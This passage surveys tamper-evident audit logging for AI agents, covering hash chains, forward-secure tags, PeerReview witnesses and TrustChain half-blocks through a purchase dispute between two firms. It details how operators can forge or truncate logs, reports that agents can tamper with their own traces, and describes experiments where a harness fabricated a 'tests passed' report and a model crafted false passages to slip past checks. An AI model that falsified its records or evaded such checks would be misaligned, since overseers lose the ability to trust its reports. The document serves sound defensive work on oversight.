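The verifier confirms that the first record has no predecessor, recomputes each hash and checks any signatures. It also checks that timestamps never go backward, each record names the one before it, the phases follow the rules, and no nonce appears twice in a session. A nonce is a random value meant to be used only once, so a repeat helps expose a copied record. If a recomputed hash doesn't match the recorded one, the verifier must flag the log as tampered with, although Sharif acknowledges elsewhere that a crash or a corrupted disk can also break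 the chain.

Suppose A's session contains five signed records: an opening record, B's quotation, the order, B's confirmation and a closing record. That evening, A sends the session hash to an outside auditor. The table shows what the auditor would find after each of three later changes.

| Check | A edits only the order | A edits the order, then redoes all later hashes and signatures | A cuts the log after the quotation and adds a new closing record |
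|---|---|---|---|
| Each `prev_hash` matches the preceding record | Fails at B's confirmation | Passes | Passes |
| Signatures | Fail at the order | Pass | Pass |
| Timestamps, record references, phases and nonces | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The log's session hash matches the auditor's copy | Passes, because A left the stored value alone | Fails | Fails |

Only the last check catches the second and third changes, and the draft's verification steps don't include it, so an auditor who followed them exactly would accept both forgeries. Sharif recommends storing session hashes in a separate append-only system, but does not tell the verifier to compare them.

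For the second change, someone at A replaces the order's hash with the hash of an order for 100 units and signs the record again with the agent's key. If B's confirmation repeated the quantity, the forger replaces its hash too. The forger then puts the hash of the new order record into the confirmation record and signs that. Finally, the forger updates the closing record, computes a new session hash and signs once more. The new log is as valid as the old one, because the forger did what the harness would have done if the order had been for 100 units.

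Forging even a long log takes little time. Sharif estimates that canonicalizing, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, so redoing 10,000 records, a busy agent's output for a day, would take about 20 seconds, and less without signatures. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) describes a hash-chained ledger for coding agents that stays on the developer's machine. A program in plain Python verified about 126,000 events a second. Since recomputing a chain takes nearly the same calculation as verifying it, someone could rewrite the ledger at a similar speed.

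Cutting off the end takes even fewer steps. A deletes the last three records, writes a new closing record after the quotation, gives the correct count for the shorter log and signs. A could also leave out the closing record, which Sharif recommends but does not require. Monitoring software should then add a substitute that records a crash as the reason the session ended. This is sensible for real crashes, but it also gives A an innocent-looking explanation for the missing order.

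The auditor's copy exposes both forgeries only if A sent the session hash before changing anything. Sharif's format doesn't create that hash until the session closes. Of the 45 coding-agent sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 19 lasted more than 24 hours. In a session that long, A could rewrite the first morning's order the next day, then send the auditor a session hash computed from the altered log.

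Sharif also lets an operator erase a record's content without breaking the chain. The operator replaces the record with a marker, called a tombstone, that gives the reason and date of deletion and keeps the original record's hash. The next record still refers to that hash, so the verifier accepts the chain. The session hash doesn't change either, so the auditor can't use their copy to detect the replacement.

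The auditor can see that A erased something, but has only A's word for why and when. No later hash covers the tombstone's text, so A could change the reason or date afterward without detection. *aiAuthZ* handles this better by adding a separate entry to the chain for each clearing.

Sharif sees the danger in letting agents record their own actions. At trust level L2 and above, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but its owner may have one. In the sample session, the agent and the gateway that records its actions both have addresses at acme.example, so one company appears to run both. If A owned the gateway, A would have both signing keys. In the implementation notes, Sharif also recommends that someone other than the operator run the append-only store. That would help more in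 the dispute with B, but the draft doesn't require it.

### Erasing old keys

An operator can make a log harder to rewrite by deleting the keys for old entries from its own machine. Cryptographers call this forward security. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described it in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed it in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

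The logger starts with a secret key $k_1$ and gives each entry a tag, a keyed checksum that nobody can compute without the key. After tagging an entry, it derives the next key and erases the old one:

$$t_i = \text{MAC}(k_i, h_i) \qquad k_{i+1} = F(k_i)$$

Here, $h_i$ is the entry's hash in the chain, $\text{MAC}$ is the function that computes the tag, and $F$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A trusted machine elsewhere has a copy of $k_1$. To verify the log, it applies $F$ repeatedly to derive every key, then recomputes every tag.

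Suppose the order is entry 200, and an intruder breaks into A's server after entry 900. The logger has erased every key up to $k_{900}$, so the intruder finds only $k_{901}$. Altering the order would require a new tag made with $k_{200}$, which the intruder can't compute from $k_{901}$. The intruder therefore can't edit the first 900 entries without detection, but can forge anything from entry 901 onward. In Bellare and Yee's version, the key changes after each time period instead of after each entry, so an intruder could also rewrite earlier entries from the current period.

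The intruder may be the agent itself. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that agents can alter the records of their own runs. If the logger had erased a key before the agent reached the log, the agent could not make a valid tag for an entry from before the erasure.

Tagging each entry separately does not stop an intruder from deleting the end of the log. If someone deletes entries 801 to 900, the other 800 tags remain valid, and a verifier who does not know how many entries to expect may accept the shorter log. Ma and Tsudik fold all the tags into one running tag and erase the separate ones. The intruder then has no tag that matches the log ending at entry 800, and cannot compute one without the erased keys.

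Forward security works less well against the operator, because A's staff install the logger and can copy $k_1$ on the first day. From that copy they can derive $k_{200}$ and every other key in a fraction of a second, then change the order and recompute the tags, and the verifier will find nothing wrong. A can claim to have erased the key but has no practical way to prove that no copy remains. Some later designs replace the tags with signatures that anyone can check, so B does not need a secret key, but these do not help if A kept the first private key.

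The log still gives A some protection from its own employees. An employee who decides in June to change a March order cannot do it alone if the logger really erased the March keys and only a different department has $k_1$. This doesn't protect B from A, because both departments belong to A.

The Agent Audit Trail draft lets the log record a change of signing keys, but does not require anyone to erase the old key or derive the new one from it. An operator who still has the old key can therefore sign a replacement for an old entry.

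### A harness that wrote false entries

All of these methods protect entries after the harness has written them. Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the harness itself writes something false. They used aider, a harness for programming agents, with the language model Claude Sonnet 5. The tasks were fourteen software repairs. Eight were based on failures from real production systems, rebuilt in small codebases with invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Each run was limited to seven minutes.

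In a test of 28 runs, aider was given a hash chain over its own record and made to falsify that record. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The chain verified every time, so it flagged none of the faults.

Two mechanical checks found all 28 alterations by comparing aider's record with a second log kept outside the harness. Dai and colleagues placed a proxy, a program that relays messages, between aider and the model. The proxy recorded every request and reply, and another recorder logged each program that started and each file that changed. Aider could not write to this second log. One check looked for messages in the log that were missing from aider's record, and found the 14 omissions. The other looked for passages in aider's record that had no counterpart in the log, and found the 14 fabrications. Neither check raised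 a false alarm on the unaltered runs.

In one of these runs, aider's record ended with a report that the tests had passed. The ledger contained the model's actual reply and nothing after it. Aider had hashed the invented report along with the rest of its record, so the chain matched.

The chain failed because aider supplied the data to be hashed. Suppose the model sends a reply $m$ and aider writes a different text, $m'$. The stored hash is then $H(h_{i-1} \parallel m')$. A verifier who recomputes the hash from $m'$ gets the same result, because $m$ was never hashed. If aider writes nothing, there is no entry to check. Keeping a copy of the log head in an auditor's files would not help, since it would be the head of the false log. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit.

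The outside ledger was useful because the model's reply passed through the proxy on its way to aider, and the proxy saved a copy that aider could not change. The hash chain does not explain the difference, since both logs had one.

Close reading did not reliably identify the false records. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each record was faithful, and included honest records from the same harness and tasks. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The second flagged 8 of the 14 records with omissions and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models flagged more of the 14 records with invented sentences; the first flagged all of them and the second flagged 11. But when the first model was asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

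### Harder tests of the outside ledger

The 28 out of 28 result comes from an easy test, because the experimenters knew in advance what was false. Dai and colleagues then changed single passages in copies of other records and ran the checks on each copy without the original. The changes also included rewrites, such as changing a failed test to a passed one.

| Set of records | Omissions found | Fabrications found | Rewrites found |
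|---|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | Not tested |
| Five harnesses, with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 |
| Three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 |

The DeepSeek runs also produced false alarms. A harness legitimately writes some text itself, so the checks need a list of such exceptions. With the exceptions named beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After the experimenters read those records and extended the list, the checks flagged only one.

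The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence because every rule was fixed before the first run. The check for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15, but these were real omissions, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls as in the runs described earlier.

Next, the experimenters gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false passages that the checks would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. The experimenters then changed one line of the check so that each ledger entry could match only one passage. The new check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

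A harness can also send the model false results. In another 14 runs, a small program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record. The proxy recorded the false results because the harness had sent them to the model. But the other recorder had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The exit code would not have revealed a change to the rest of the output.

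The operator still controlled the ledger kept outside the harness. The experiments assume that whoever runs the test environment is honest. If A ran aider, the proxy and the ledger, A could alter both the harness's record and the ledger so that they matched. Dai and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for a copy that the operator could not change. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. They checked only one provider, and the method fails if the provider keeps no copies.

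In the dispute over the components, the provider's copy could show that A's model had told the harness to order 1,000 units, but it would not contain the message the harness then sent to B. Outside A, only B has a copy of that message.

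## PeerReview: parties that hold each other's signed log heads

B's copy of the order is better evidence if A has signed it, and better still if A's signature also covers the rest of A's log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system that does this for networked computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log and includes a signed log head in every message it sends. A could still rewrite its log and sign the new version, as it could with Sharif's format, but B would already have A's signature on the old one.

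### A signed log head in every message

A PeerReview log contains every message that a computer sends or receives, along with the other inputs and outputs of the program under audit. Entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ such as SEND or RECV, and content $c_k$. Its hash is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \parallel s_k \parallel t_k \parallel H(c_k))$$

Sequence numbers must increase but may skip values, so a timestamp can serve as one. Because the formula uses only a hash of the content, a computer can show that its chain is intact without sending the full content of every entry.

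The computer commits to its log up to entry $k$ by signing $s_k$ and $h_k$ together. Haeberlen and colleagues call this signed log head an authenticator. It is 156 bytes long in their implementation.

If A and B used PeerReview for the purchase, they would exchange the order like this:

1. A adds a SEND entry with the order to its log. The entry has sequence number 20, and its hash is b40d (again made up).
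2. A sends B the order, the preceding hash, the number 20 and a signature on 20 and b40d.
3. B computes the hash from the order and the preceding hash. If A's signature does not fit the result, B discards the message.
4. Otherwise, B adds a RECV entry to its own log, with the order and A's authenticator, and replies with an acknowledgment that includes B's own signed log head.
5. A checks B's signature in the same way and keeps B's log head.

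Each firm now has proof that the other logged the order. A can't invent a message from B, because the entry would need B's signature. A also can't leave the order out of its log undetected, because B has A's signed log head, which A computed from the order's entry. This protects only messages between the parties, so A could still fail to record an internal event, such as a manager's approval.

### Signing one order or the whole log

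A's signature on its log head, b40d, commits A to the order and to every earlier entry in its log, because b40d depends on all of them. If the two firms signed only the order, A's signature would commit A to nothing else in its log.

Suppose an earlier entry in A's log shows that a manager approved the purchase of 1,000 units. Once the dispute begins, someone at A changes the number to 100 so that A can argue that its agent exceeded its authority. The table compares what B could prove about this and other changes.

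| What A does after the order | B has A's signature on the order only | B has the signed log head sent with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the order to 100 units | B can prove the original quantity | The same |
| Changes the manager's earlier approval to 100 units | B can prove nothing | A's log no longer matches the head |
| Deletes an earlier order to another supplier | B can prove nothing | A's log no longer matches the head |
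| Inserts a false cancellation right after the order | B can prove nothing | B can prove nothing without a later head from A |

B cannot read the approval from the log head. To find out whether it changed, B or an arbitrator has to make A produce the log from the approval through the order, which may reveal other business. Even then, a mismatch shows only that A altered something.

### Proof that one party kept two histories

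A might try to keep both versions and show each to a different audience. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has 10 units of storage. It grants 5 units to one client and 8 to another. Each client receives a proper reply, and if the server keeps a separate log for each, both logs look correct. Only someone who sees both logs can tell that the server has granted 13 units.

In the purchase, A could keep the original log for B and a rewritten one for its bank, in which entry 20 is an order for 100 units. B would have A's signature on 20 and b40d, and the bank would have A's signature on 20 and 19f6. Since an honest log has only one entry 20, the two signatures prove that A kept two histories. Anyone with A's public key can check this without trusting B or the bank, but the signatures don't show which history is true.

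A could avoid such an obvious contradiction by sending the bank a signed head only for entry 21 of the rewritten log, with the hash 5a07. A checker would then ask A for the entries that connect the two heads. A cannot feasibly find an entry that leads from b40d to 5a07. The rewritten entries do lead to 5a07, but they give entry 20 the hash 19f6, which contradicts the hash b40d that A signed for B.

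Someone has to compare the two heads, so PeerReview assigns each computer a set of witnesses, which are other computers that audit it. Everyone who receives an authenticator must forward it to the sender's witnesses. Each witness periodically takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers, requests all the entries between them, and checks that the other authenticators fit the same chain. The witness also finds the authenticators that the audited computer received from others and forwards them to those computers' witnesses, in case the audited computer was hiding them for an accomplice.

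### Checking behavior by replay

The witnesses also check whether the computer behaved correctly. A reference program defines the correct behavior. A witness downloads the entries added since its last audit, starts its own copy of the program from a saved snapshot, and feeds in the recorded inputs. If the program's outputs differ from those in the log, the witness can publish the log segment and the authenticator. Anyone can repeat the replay, so a dishonest witness cannot frame a computer that behaved correctly.

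A computer that doesn't answer its witnesses may be hiding something or may have a bad connection. PeerReview therefore marks it as suspected, not exposed, and other computers can refuse to interact with it until it answers.

Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest computer, even through a chain of messages, every honest computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty computers involved. No honest computer is ever exposed or suspected forever. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

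- The audited program always produces the same outputs from the same inputs.
- Messages between honest computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can break the hash function or forge an honest computer's signature.
- Each key belongs to a known identity, so an exposed party cannot return under a new name.
- The witnesses have the reference program and can start it from a snapshot.
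- Either the computer itself or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

If the last assumption fails, the witnesses may miss a fault, but they still cannot expose an honest computer. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and the actual delay depends on how often the witnesses audit.

Replay also cannot show that an input was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. If the program processed the false reading correctly, replay reveals no fault.

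The paper suggests that organizations could act as witnesses for their partners. That would be awkward for A, because B would see A's messages to other suppliers, including their prices. An independent auditor would suit the two firms better.

### Three applications and the measured costs

Haeberlen and colleagues applied PeerReview to three systems: a network file server, a video streaming system whose viewers pass the stream on to one another, and ePOST, an email service that stores messages on its users' computers. In one ePOST test, three faulty computers held all the main copies of an object and falsely reported that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and ePOST restored the object from its archive.

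In the video test, one of 100 viewers tried to receive the stream without passing it on. When it refused outright, PeerReview exposed it and the others stopped sending it video. When it forwarded video only after a challenge from its witnesses, it still received most of the stream but had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

The measurements come from servers with two 2.5 GHz processors.

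| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 0.078 milliseconds | 1.624 milliseconds |
| File server capacity, with two witnesses per server | Full | About one-third |
| Network traffic per ePOST computer, with five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Log growth per ePOST computer | No PeerReview log | 14.4 megabytes per hour |

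Signatures account for most of the added time. A delay of 1.5 milliseconds matters for a file server on a local network, but it would hardly matter for an agent, since a language model often takes seconds to reply. The file server lost capacity because each server also had to replay the work of two others. When the servers postponed audits until quiet periods, they could handle short bursts at almost full speed. At the measured rate, an ePOST computer's log would reach roughly 125 gigabytes in a year.

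*CFT-Forensics*, a 2023 paper on a related system, reports that each PeerReview message requires a hash and a signature in both directions, and that both parties store a copy of it. Forwarding authenticators between witnesses adds much more traffic, which grows with the square of the number of witnesses. *TNIC* (2025) describes a version of PeerReview that uses trusted network hardware, partly to reduce the number of messages.

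The number of witnesses depends on how certain detection has to be. If up to a fraction $\varphi$ of $N$ computers may be faulty, the full guarantee requires $\varphi N$ witnesses for each. With 10% faulty and ordinary broadband of the time, Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ePOST could grow to about 130 computers. If users accept a small probability $P_f$ that some computer has only faulty witnesses, each needs just

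$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil$$

witnesses. With 10,000 computers, 10% of them faulty, and $P_f$ at one in a million, this comes to 10 witnesses instead of 1,000. By also forwarding only a random sample of authenticators, ePOST could grow beyond 10,000 computers, at the price of a one-in-a-million chance of missing any given fault. A dispute between two firms would need few witnesses in any case.

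### Agents whose outputs vary

Ordinary programs can also behave differently from one run to the next. Haeberlen and colleagues dealt with this by recording the causes, such as the time of each event and the seed, the starting value for a program's random numbers. The file server also needed a 467-line change to the Linux kernel. Some programs must keep their future random numbers secret, so they can't give auditors the seed. *CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, describes a way for these programs to prove that their random numbers were generated correctly without revealing future ones.

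A language model usually picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. Recording the random seed helps but doesn't remove all the variation. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model always chose the most likely token, yet produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) attribute such variation partly to servers processing several requests together, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. A small rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it.

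An honest agent could therefore fail PeerReview's replay. In ePOST, timing bugs similarly made the replay differ from the original run although nobody had cheated. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for agents that buy services from one another over a blockchain, marks this kind of check as "unavailable" for services that use language models. It relies on economic incentives and reputation instead.

Exact replay is possible under strict conditions. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) requires the same seed, software and type of graphics processor. Each of several checkers can then rerun one segment of an output, starting from the text before it. Du and Chen also require fixed model weights and a server that handles one request at a time. For models that a provider hosts under ordinary conditions, they instead use repeated runs, which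 give only a statistical result.

*DiFR* needs only an approximate match. With a shared seed, more than 98% of the provider's and checker's tokens match, which is enough to detect a compressed version of the model within 300 tokens, almost without error. For A's order, such a check could support the claim that a particular model produced the instruction to buy 1,000 units, but it could not establish whether the purchase was sensible.

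Auditors can also replay the harness without rerunning the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records each model or tool response under a hash of the request. During a replay, the software returns the recorded response instead of calling the model again. An auditor could use this to check that A's harness, given the model's instruction to order 1,000 units, would send an order for 1,000. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes this from rerunning the agent with a live model, which may act differently the second time.

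The recorded response is then an input like the weather station's reading, and a harness that recorded a false response could pass the replay. Dai and colleagues caught such false records by keeping a copy outside the harness. Under PeerReview, the model provider could sign each response and include its own log head. A would then need the provider's signature for any response in its log.

The checks on signatures, chains and conflicting heads don't require a replay, so they work the same way for an agent as for a file server. Haeberlen and colleagues note that auditors can also check a log against written rules instead of a reference program. For example, A could have a rule that any order above €10,000 needs a manager's approval. An auditor could apply that rule to the €40,000 order even if the model worded its instruction differently in every run.

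### Countersigned log heads in the Civilization Framework

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes a similar exchange for people's AI agents. A "civilization" is one person, that person's permanent ledger, and the agents that work from it. When two civilizations reconcile their records, they exchange summaries of what each has committed to, find where the summaries differ, and transfer only the differences. Each also countersigns the other's current log head, which gives both a checkpoint of the other's history.

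PeerReview sends a log head with every message, whereas Liu's systems exchange heads only when they reconcile. If A and B reconciled every Monday, the log heads alone would not stop A from rewriting Tuesday's entries before the next Monday. Liu partly addresses this by requiring different signatures for different kinds of entry. The sender alone signs routine information, and the recipient returns a receipt. A change to a commitment, such as a new deadline, needs both signatures before it counts as settled in either ledger. Disagreements and proposals that the other side leaves unanswered for too long go to the two people in charge.

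Liu argues that the countersigned heads also protect against a party that shows different histories to different partners. But each reconciliation involves only two parties, so A's bank and B would still have to compare the heads they received. In PeerReview, witnesses make that comparison.

Liu has not tested the exchange between two people's systems. The working software covers only one person's agents, and Liu runs both of its existing deployments. The two deployments had recorded about 258,000 ledger events by July 2026 but had not yet reconciled with each other. A planned field study among engineers has produced no measurements.

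The paper's one completed experiment, with 1,908 trials, tested how a language model responds to a wrong claim from another agent. When the model could search the web but not open pages or run code, it adopted the claim in 54.2% of trials if it saw the claim first and in 31.6% if it had already recorded its own answer. Liu calls these results exploratory because the model exceeded its limit on tool calls too often. The results offer some support for Liu's rule that an agent should record its own judgment before reading the other side's, but the experiment did not involve countersigned log heads.

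## TrustChain: a ledger in which both parties sign each interaction

In PeerReview, B's acknowledgment proves that B logged A's order, but not that B agreed to it. In TrustChain, a ledger from Delft University of Technology, B copies the order into its own log and signs the copy. Each firm then holds the other's signature on the order for 1,000 units.

### From file sharing to AI agents

*TrustChain* (Otte, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2020) describes a ledger designed to let strangers deal with one another without a central authority. In a one-month test, a video application called Tribler recorded transfers of internet bandwidth between volunteers, and both users signed each record. The test involved 917 identities, though some people may have had more than one. By April 2020 the ledger contained more than 64 million transactions, according to *XChange* (de Vos, Ileri and Pouwelse, 2020), which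 describes a trading system built on the ledger.

*Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) presented the design as an Internet-Draft. The first version dates from January 2018 and the second from June, and the draft expired that December. It specifies SHA-256 as the hash function but not exactly what to hash, so two programs that followed it could compute different hashes for the same record.

*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) defines the hash and adapts the ledger to AI agents. Iftode, who is also at Delft, posted the first version on March 2, 2026, and the second on June 9. The second version added a log for actions an agent takes on its own. It expires on December 11, and the IETF's document history lists no later version. Like Sharif's format, it is an individual draft, not a standard. Iftode has written software for it in Rust and Python that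 passes 998 tests in total, but gives no measurements from use between organizations.

### What a half-block contains

The 2026 draft records an interaction as two half-blocks, one in each party's chain. The party that starts the interaction writes a proposal, and the other party answers with an agreement. Suppose A's proposal, an order, is number 20 in A's chain and B's agreement is number 57 in B's. The short hashes are made up, as before.

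| Field | A's proposal | B's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| `public_key` | A's key | B's key |
| `sequence_number` | 20 | 57 |
| `link_public_key` | B's key | A's key |
| `link_sequence_number` | 0, because B has not answered yet | 20 |
| `previous_hash` | The hash of A's block 19 | The hash of B's block 56 |
| `block_type` | `proposal` | `agreement` |
| `transaction` | 1,000 units at €40 | An exact copy |
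| `timestamp` | The time on A's clock | The time on B's clock |
| `block_hash` | b40d | 6ac3 |
| `signature` | A's signature on b40d | B's signature on 6ac3 |

To compute the hash, the software takes the first eight fields and an empty signature field, sorts them by name, writes them as JSON without spaces and applies SHA-256. It then signs the hash with Ed25519.

Unlike Sharif's canonical form, this one has no rule for how to write numbers, so if B's software rewrites 40 as 40.0 before checking the hash, it may reject a genuine order.

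### The exchange

The order goes through four steps:

1. A creates block 20, signs it, adds it to its own chain and sends it to B.
2. B checks that the proposal names B's key and that A's signature is valid. B also checks that it has no other block 20 from A, then stores the proposal.
3. B copies the order into block 57, enters A's key and the number 20 as the link, signs the block and sends it to A.
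4. A checks B's key and signature, finds its own block 20, and confirms that the two orders match. It then stores B's agreement.

Both firms now have both half-blocks. A can't produce an agreement for 100 units, and B can't produce one for 10,000, because each would need the other's signature. If B never answers, A's proposal stays in A's chain without a matching half-block from B.

Iftode recommends running these steps in a sidecar, a separate program that runs alongside each agent and intercepts the agent's outgoing web requests, so the agent's own code needs no changes. However, B's sidecar might sign the agreement before B's sales agent has looked at the order. The two firms should settle in advance whether that signature means B accepted the order or only received it.

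Encryption also limits what the sidecars can record. Most web requests use HTTPS, and for these the sidecars complete their exchange before the encrypted connection opens. A's sidecar normally can't read what passes through that connection, so it would record that A contacted B but not that A ordered 1,000 units, unless A's agent gave it the order separately.

### Changing, deleting and moving the order

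Suppose block 19 in A's chain records that the purchasing agent may order up to 1,000 units at a time. Block 20 records the order, and block 21 records that a manager approved it afterward.

If someone at A changes the quantity in block 20 and nothing else, a verifier who recomputes the hash will not get b40d. The draft's ten validity checks include checking A's signature on the stored hash, but not recomputing the hash. The stored hash is still b40d, so a verifier who followed the list exactly would accept the altered block. Comparing the block with B's agreement would still reveal the change. Iftode's software may well recompute the hash, but another developer working only from the list could leave that step out.

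A more careful forger recomputes the hash of block 20, signs it again with A's key and does the same for block 21. This makes A's chain consistent again, which is possible in any log whose keeper holds the only key. The next table assumes that A does this after every change. B can supply both documents the arbitrator needs for the comparison.

| What A does | Compared with B's agreement | Compared with A's original proposal |
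|---|---|---|
| Changes the order to 100 units | The quantities differ | A signed two versions of block 20 |
| Deletes the order and gives the approval number 20 | Block 20 is not a proposal | A signed two versions of block 20 |
| Moves the approval ahead of the order | Block 20 is not a proposal | A signed two versions of block 20 |
| Cuts off the chain after block 19 | Block 20 is missing | A signed a block that its chain no longer contains |
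| Changes the agent's limit in block 19 to 100 units | No mismatch | A signed two versions of block 20 |
| Changes the approval in block 21 to 100 units | No mismatch | No mismatch |

The original proposal is the better evidence in every row where the two differ. B's agreement alone can't prove that A placed the order, because B could have written block 57 without receiving one. B therefore has to keep A's proposal for as long as a dispute is possible.

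B must also keep the whole proposal. If B saves the quantity, the hash and the signature but discards the timestamp, nobody can recompute b40d and so show that A's signature belongs to an order for 1,000 units. B also needs evidence from outside the ledger that the key is A's, such as a contract that lists it.

With both half-blocks, the arbitrator can resolve the conflict between A's two versions. A has signed an order for 1,000 units and an order for 100, and the signatures don't show which came first. But B signed only the order for 1,000, so that is the only quantity both firms agreed to.

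### The missing hash

Changing the agent's limit in block 19 would help A argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. B's agreement doesn't expose this change because it identifies A's proposal only by A's key, the number 20 and the copied order, without the proposal's hash. A can change block 19, put block 19's new hash into block 20 and sign the order for 1,000 units again. B's agreement still matches the new block 20.

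The original design did not have this weakness. Otte and colleagues put each transaction in a single block that both parties signed and added to their chains. Because a party could reorder its own chain and recompute the hashes, they also included in each block the hash of the latest block in the counterparty's chain. The shared block for the order would then contain the hashes of A's block 19 and B's block 56. If A changed block 19, its hash would no longer match the one in the shared block, and A would need B's signature on a replacement. De Vos and colleagues add that B could prove the fraud by revealing both the correct block and A's altered one.

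Pouwelse's 2018 draft refers to a previous hash for each party, although its list of fields includes only the requester's. Iftode's agreement contains only the hash of B's own previous block. B can detect a change to block 19 only from its stored copy of A's proposal, which contains the old hash. If B deletes that copy to save space, B's own chain contains nothing that ties A to its earlier records. Adding the proposal's hash to the agreement would take 64 more characters and tie B's signature to one version of A's history.

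### Double-sign and double-countersign fraud

TrustChain lets others prove that a party signed contradictory records, but it does not prevent the party from signing them. Iftode defines two such offenses. One is double-sign fraud, which means signing two different blocks with the same key and sequence number, as A did with block 20. PeerReview also detects this offense.

Double-countersign fraud means signing two different agreements to one proposal. For example, B could accept A's order in block 57, accept it again in block 60, and show both agreements to a bank as evidence of €80,000 in sales. To detect the fraud, the bank would need to notice that both refer to A's block 20. Otte and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a party reuses the other's signature to claim credit for one transaction twice.

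Someone has to see both conflicting blocks to detect the fraud. PeerReview assigns witnesses to look for such conflicts, whereas TrustChain's participants request parts of one another's chains and compare them. In an example from Otte and colleagues, A hides a transaction with C and shows others only a conflicting one with D. Another participant discovers the fraud by examining C's chain. De Vos and colleagues concede that some fraud may go undetected for a while. B has a strong reason to compare copies once A disputes the price, but a bank that has only A's version may never ask B for the other version.

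The penalty is a lower trust score, which other participants can use to decide whether to deal with A. Iftode multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust} = \text{connectivity} \times \text{integrity} \times \text{diversity}$$

Connectivity measures how well past interactions link a party to a chosen set of trusted participants. Diversity depends on how many different partners the party has had. Integrity is the fraction of the chain before the first error. A proven double signature sets the score to zero regardless of these three measures.

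The integrity number can be misleading. If A falsified and re-signed block 20 but forgot to update block 21, the first error would be at block 21, and A's integrity would be 20/21, or about 95%. The overall score is also oddly scaled. Iftode calculates connectivity by dividing a value that can't exceed 1 by 3, so the overall score can't exceed one-third, whereas the chosen trusted participants automatically score 1. An arbitrator would do better to ignore the scores and compare the blocks.

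### Audit blocks, which one party signs alone

Many of an agent's actions have no counterparty that could sign, such as running a program on its own machine, calling a service that does not support TrustChain, or making an internal decision. In 2018 Pouwelse explicitly ruled out records with only one signature. Iftode allows them as audit blocks, in which the agent's key appears as both the creator and the counterparty. Audit blocks go on the agent's single chain, along with its proposals and agreements.

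The operator can choose how much to record. The minimal level covers only tool calls and errors. The standard level adds the model's decisions, changes to settings or permissions, and human interventions. The fullest level also includes calls to outside services and every web request and response. At the minimal level, A's chain would contain neither the agent's purchasing limit nor the manager's approval, so the parties would need other records to settle a later dispute over the agent's authority.

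A can change the approval in block 21 because nobody else has signed it or holds a copy. To address this, Iftode proposes anchoring the chain's latest hash with an outside party every 100 blocks or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The draft requires anchoring for chains that serve as evidence for auditors, insurers or regulators, but anything added after the last anchor can still be rewritten.

A's next order can have a similar effect. If A orders packaging from firm C in block 22, the proposal that C receives contains the hash of block 21, so A can no longer change the approval without contradicting C's copy. De Vos and colleagues similarly noted that an offer to trade, which only one party signs in their system, is not fixed in time until its author makes a transaction with someone else. This protection requires no extra steps, but an auditor has to know that C exists and persuade it to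 hand over its copy.

Neither method helps if A never writes the audit block. Iftode suggests recording actions in the sidecar, so that the agent's own code cannot skip the recording, and specifying in contracts which actions must be recorded. B could then cite a missing record as a breach of contract if B had other evidence that the action took place.

### Storage and speed

Each half-block has two keys and two hashes of 64 hexadecimal characters each and a signature of 128, which makes 384 characters in addition to the order's text. Each firm stores both half-blocks, so it stores 768 of these characters per order, or 768 megabytes for a million orders. A binary format would halve these figures. The order's text appears four times, once in each half-block at each firm.

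For long contracts, the parties could put a hash of the document in the transaction and keep the text elsewhere, which would also help keep the terms confidential. Iftode lets participants request any part of one another's chains and sets no rules about business secrets, so a rival supplier that asked for A's chain might learn B's price. If a document is easy to guess, as a short order is, the parties should add a long random value before hashing and keep that value private.

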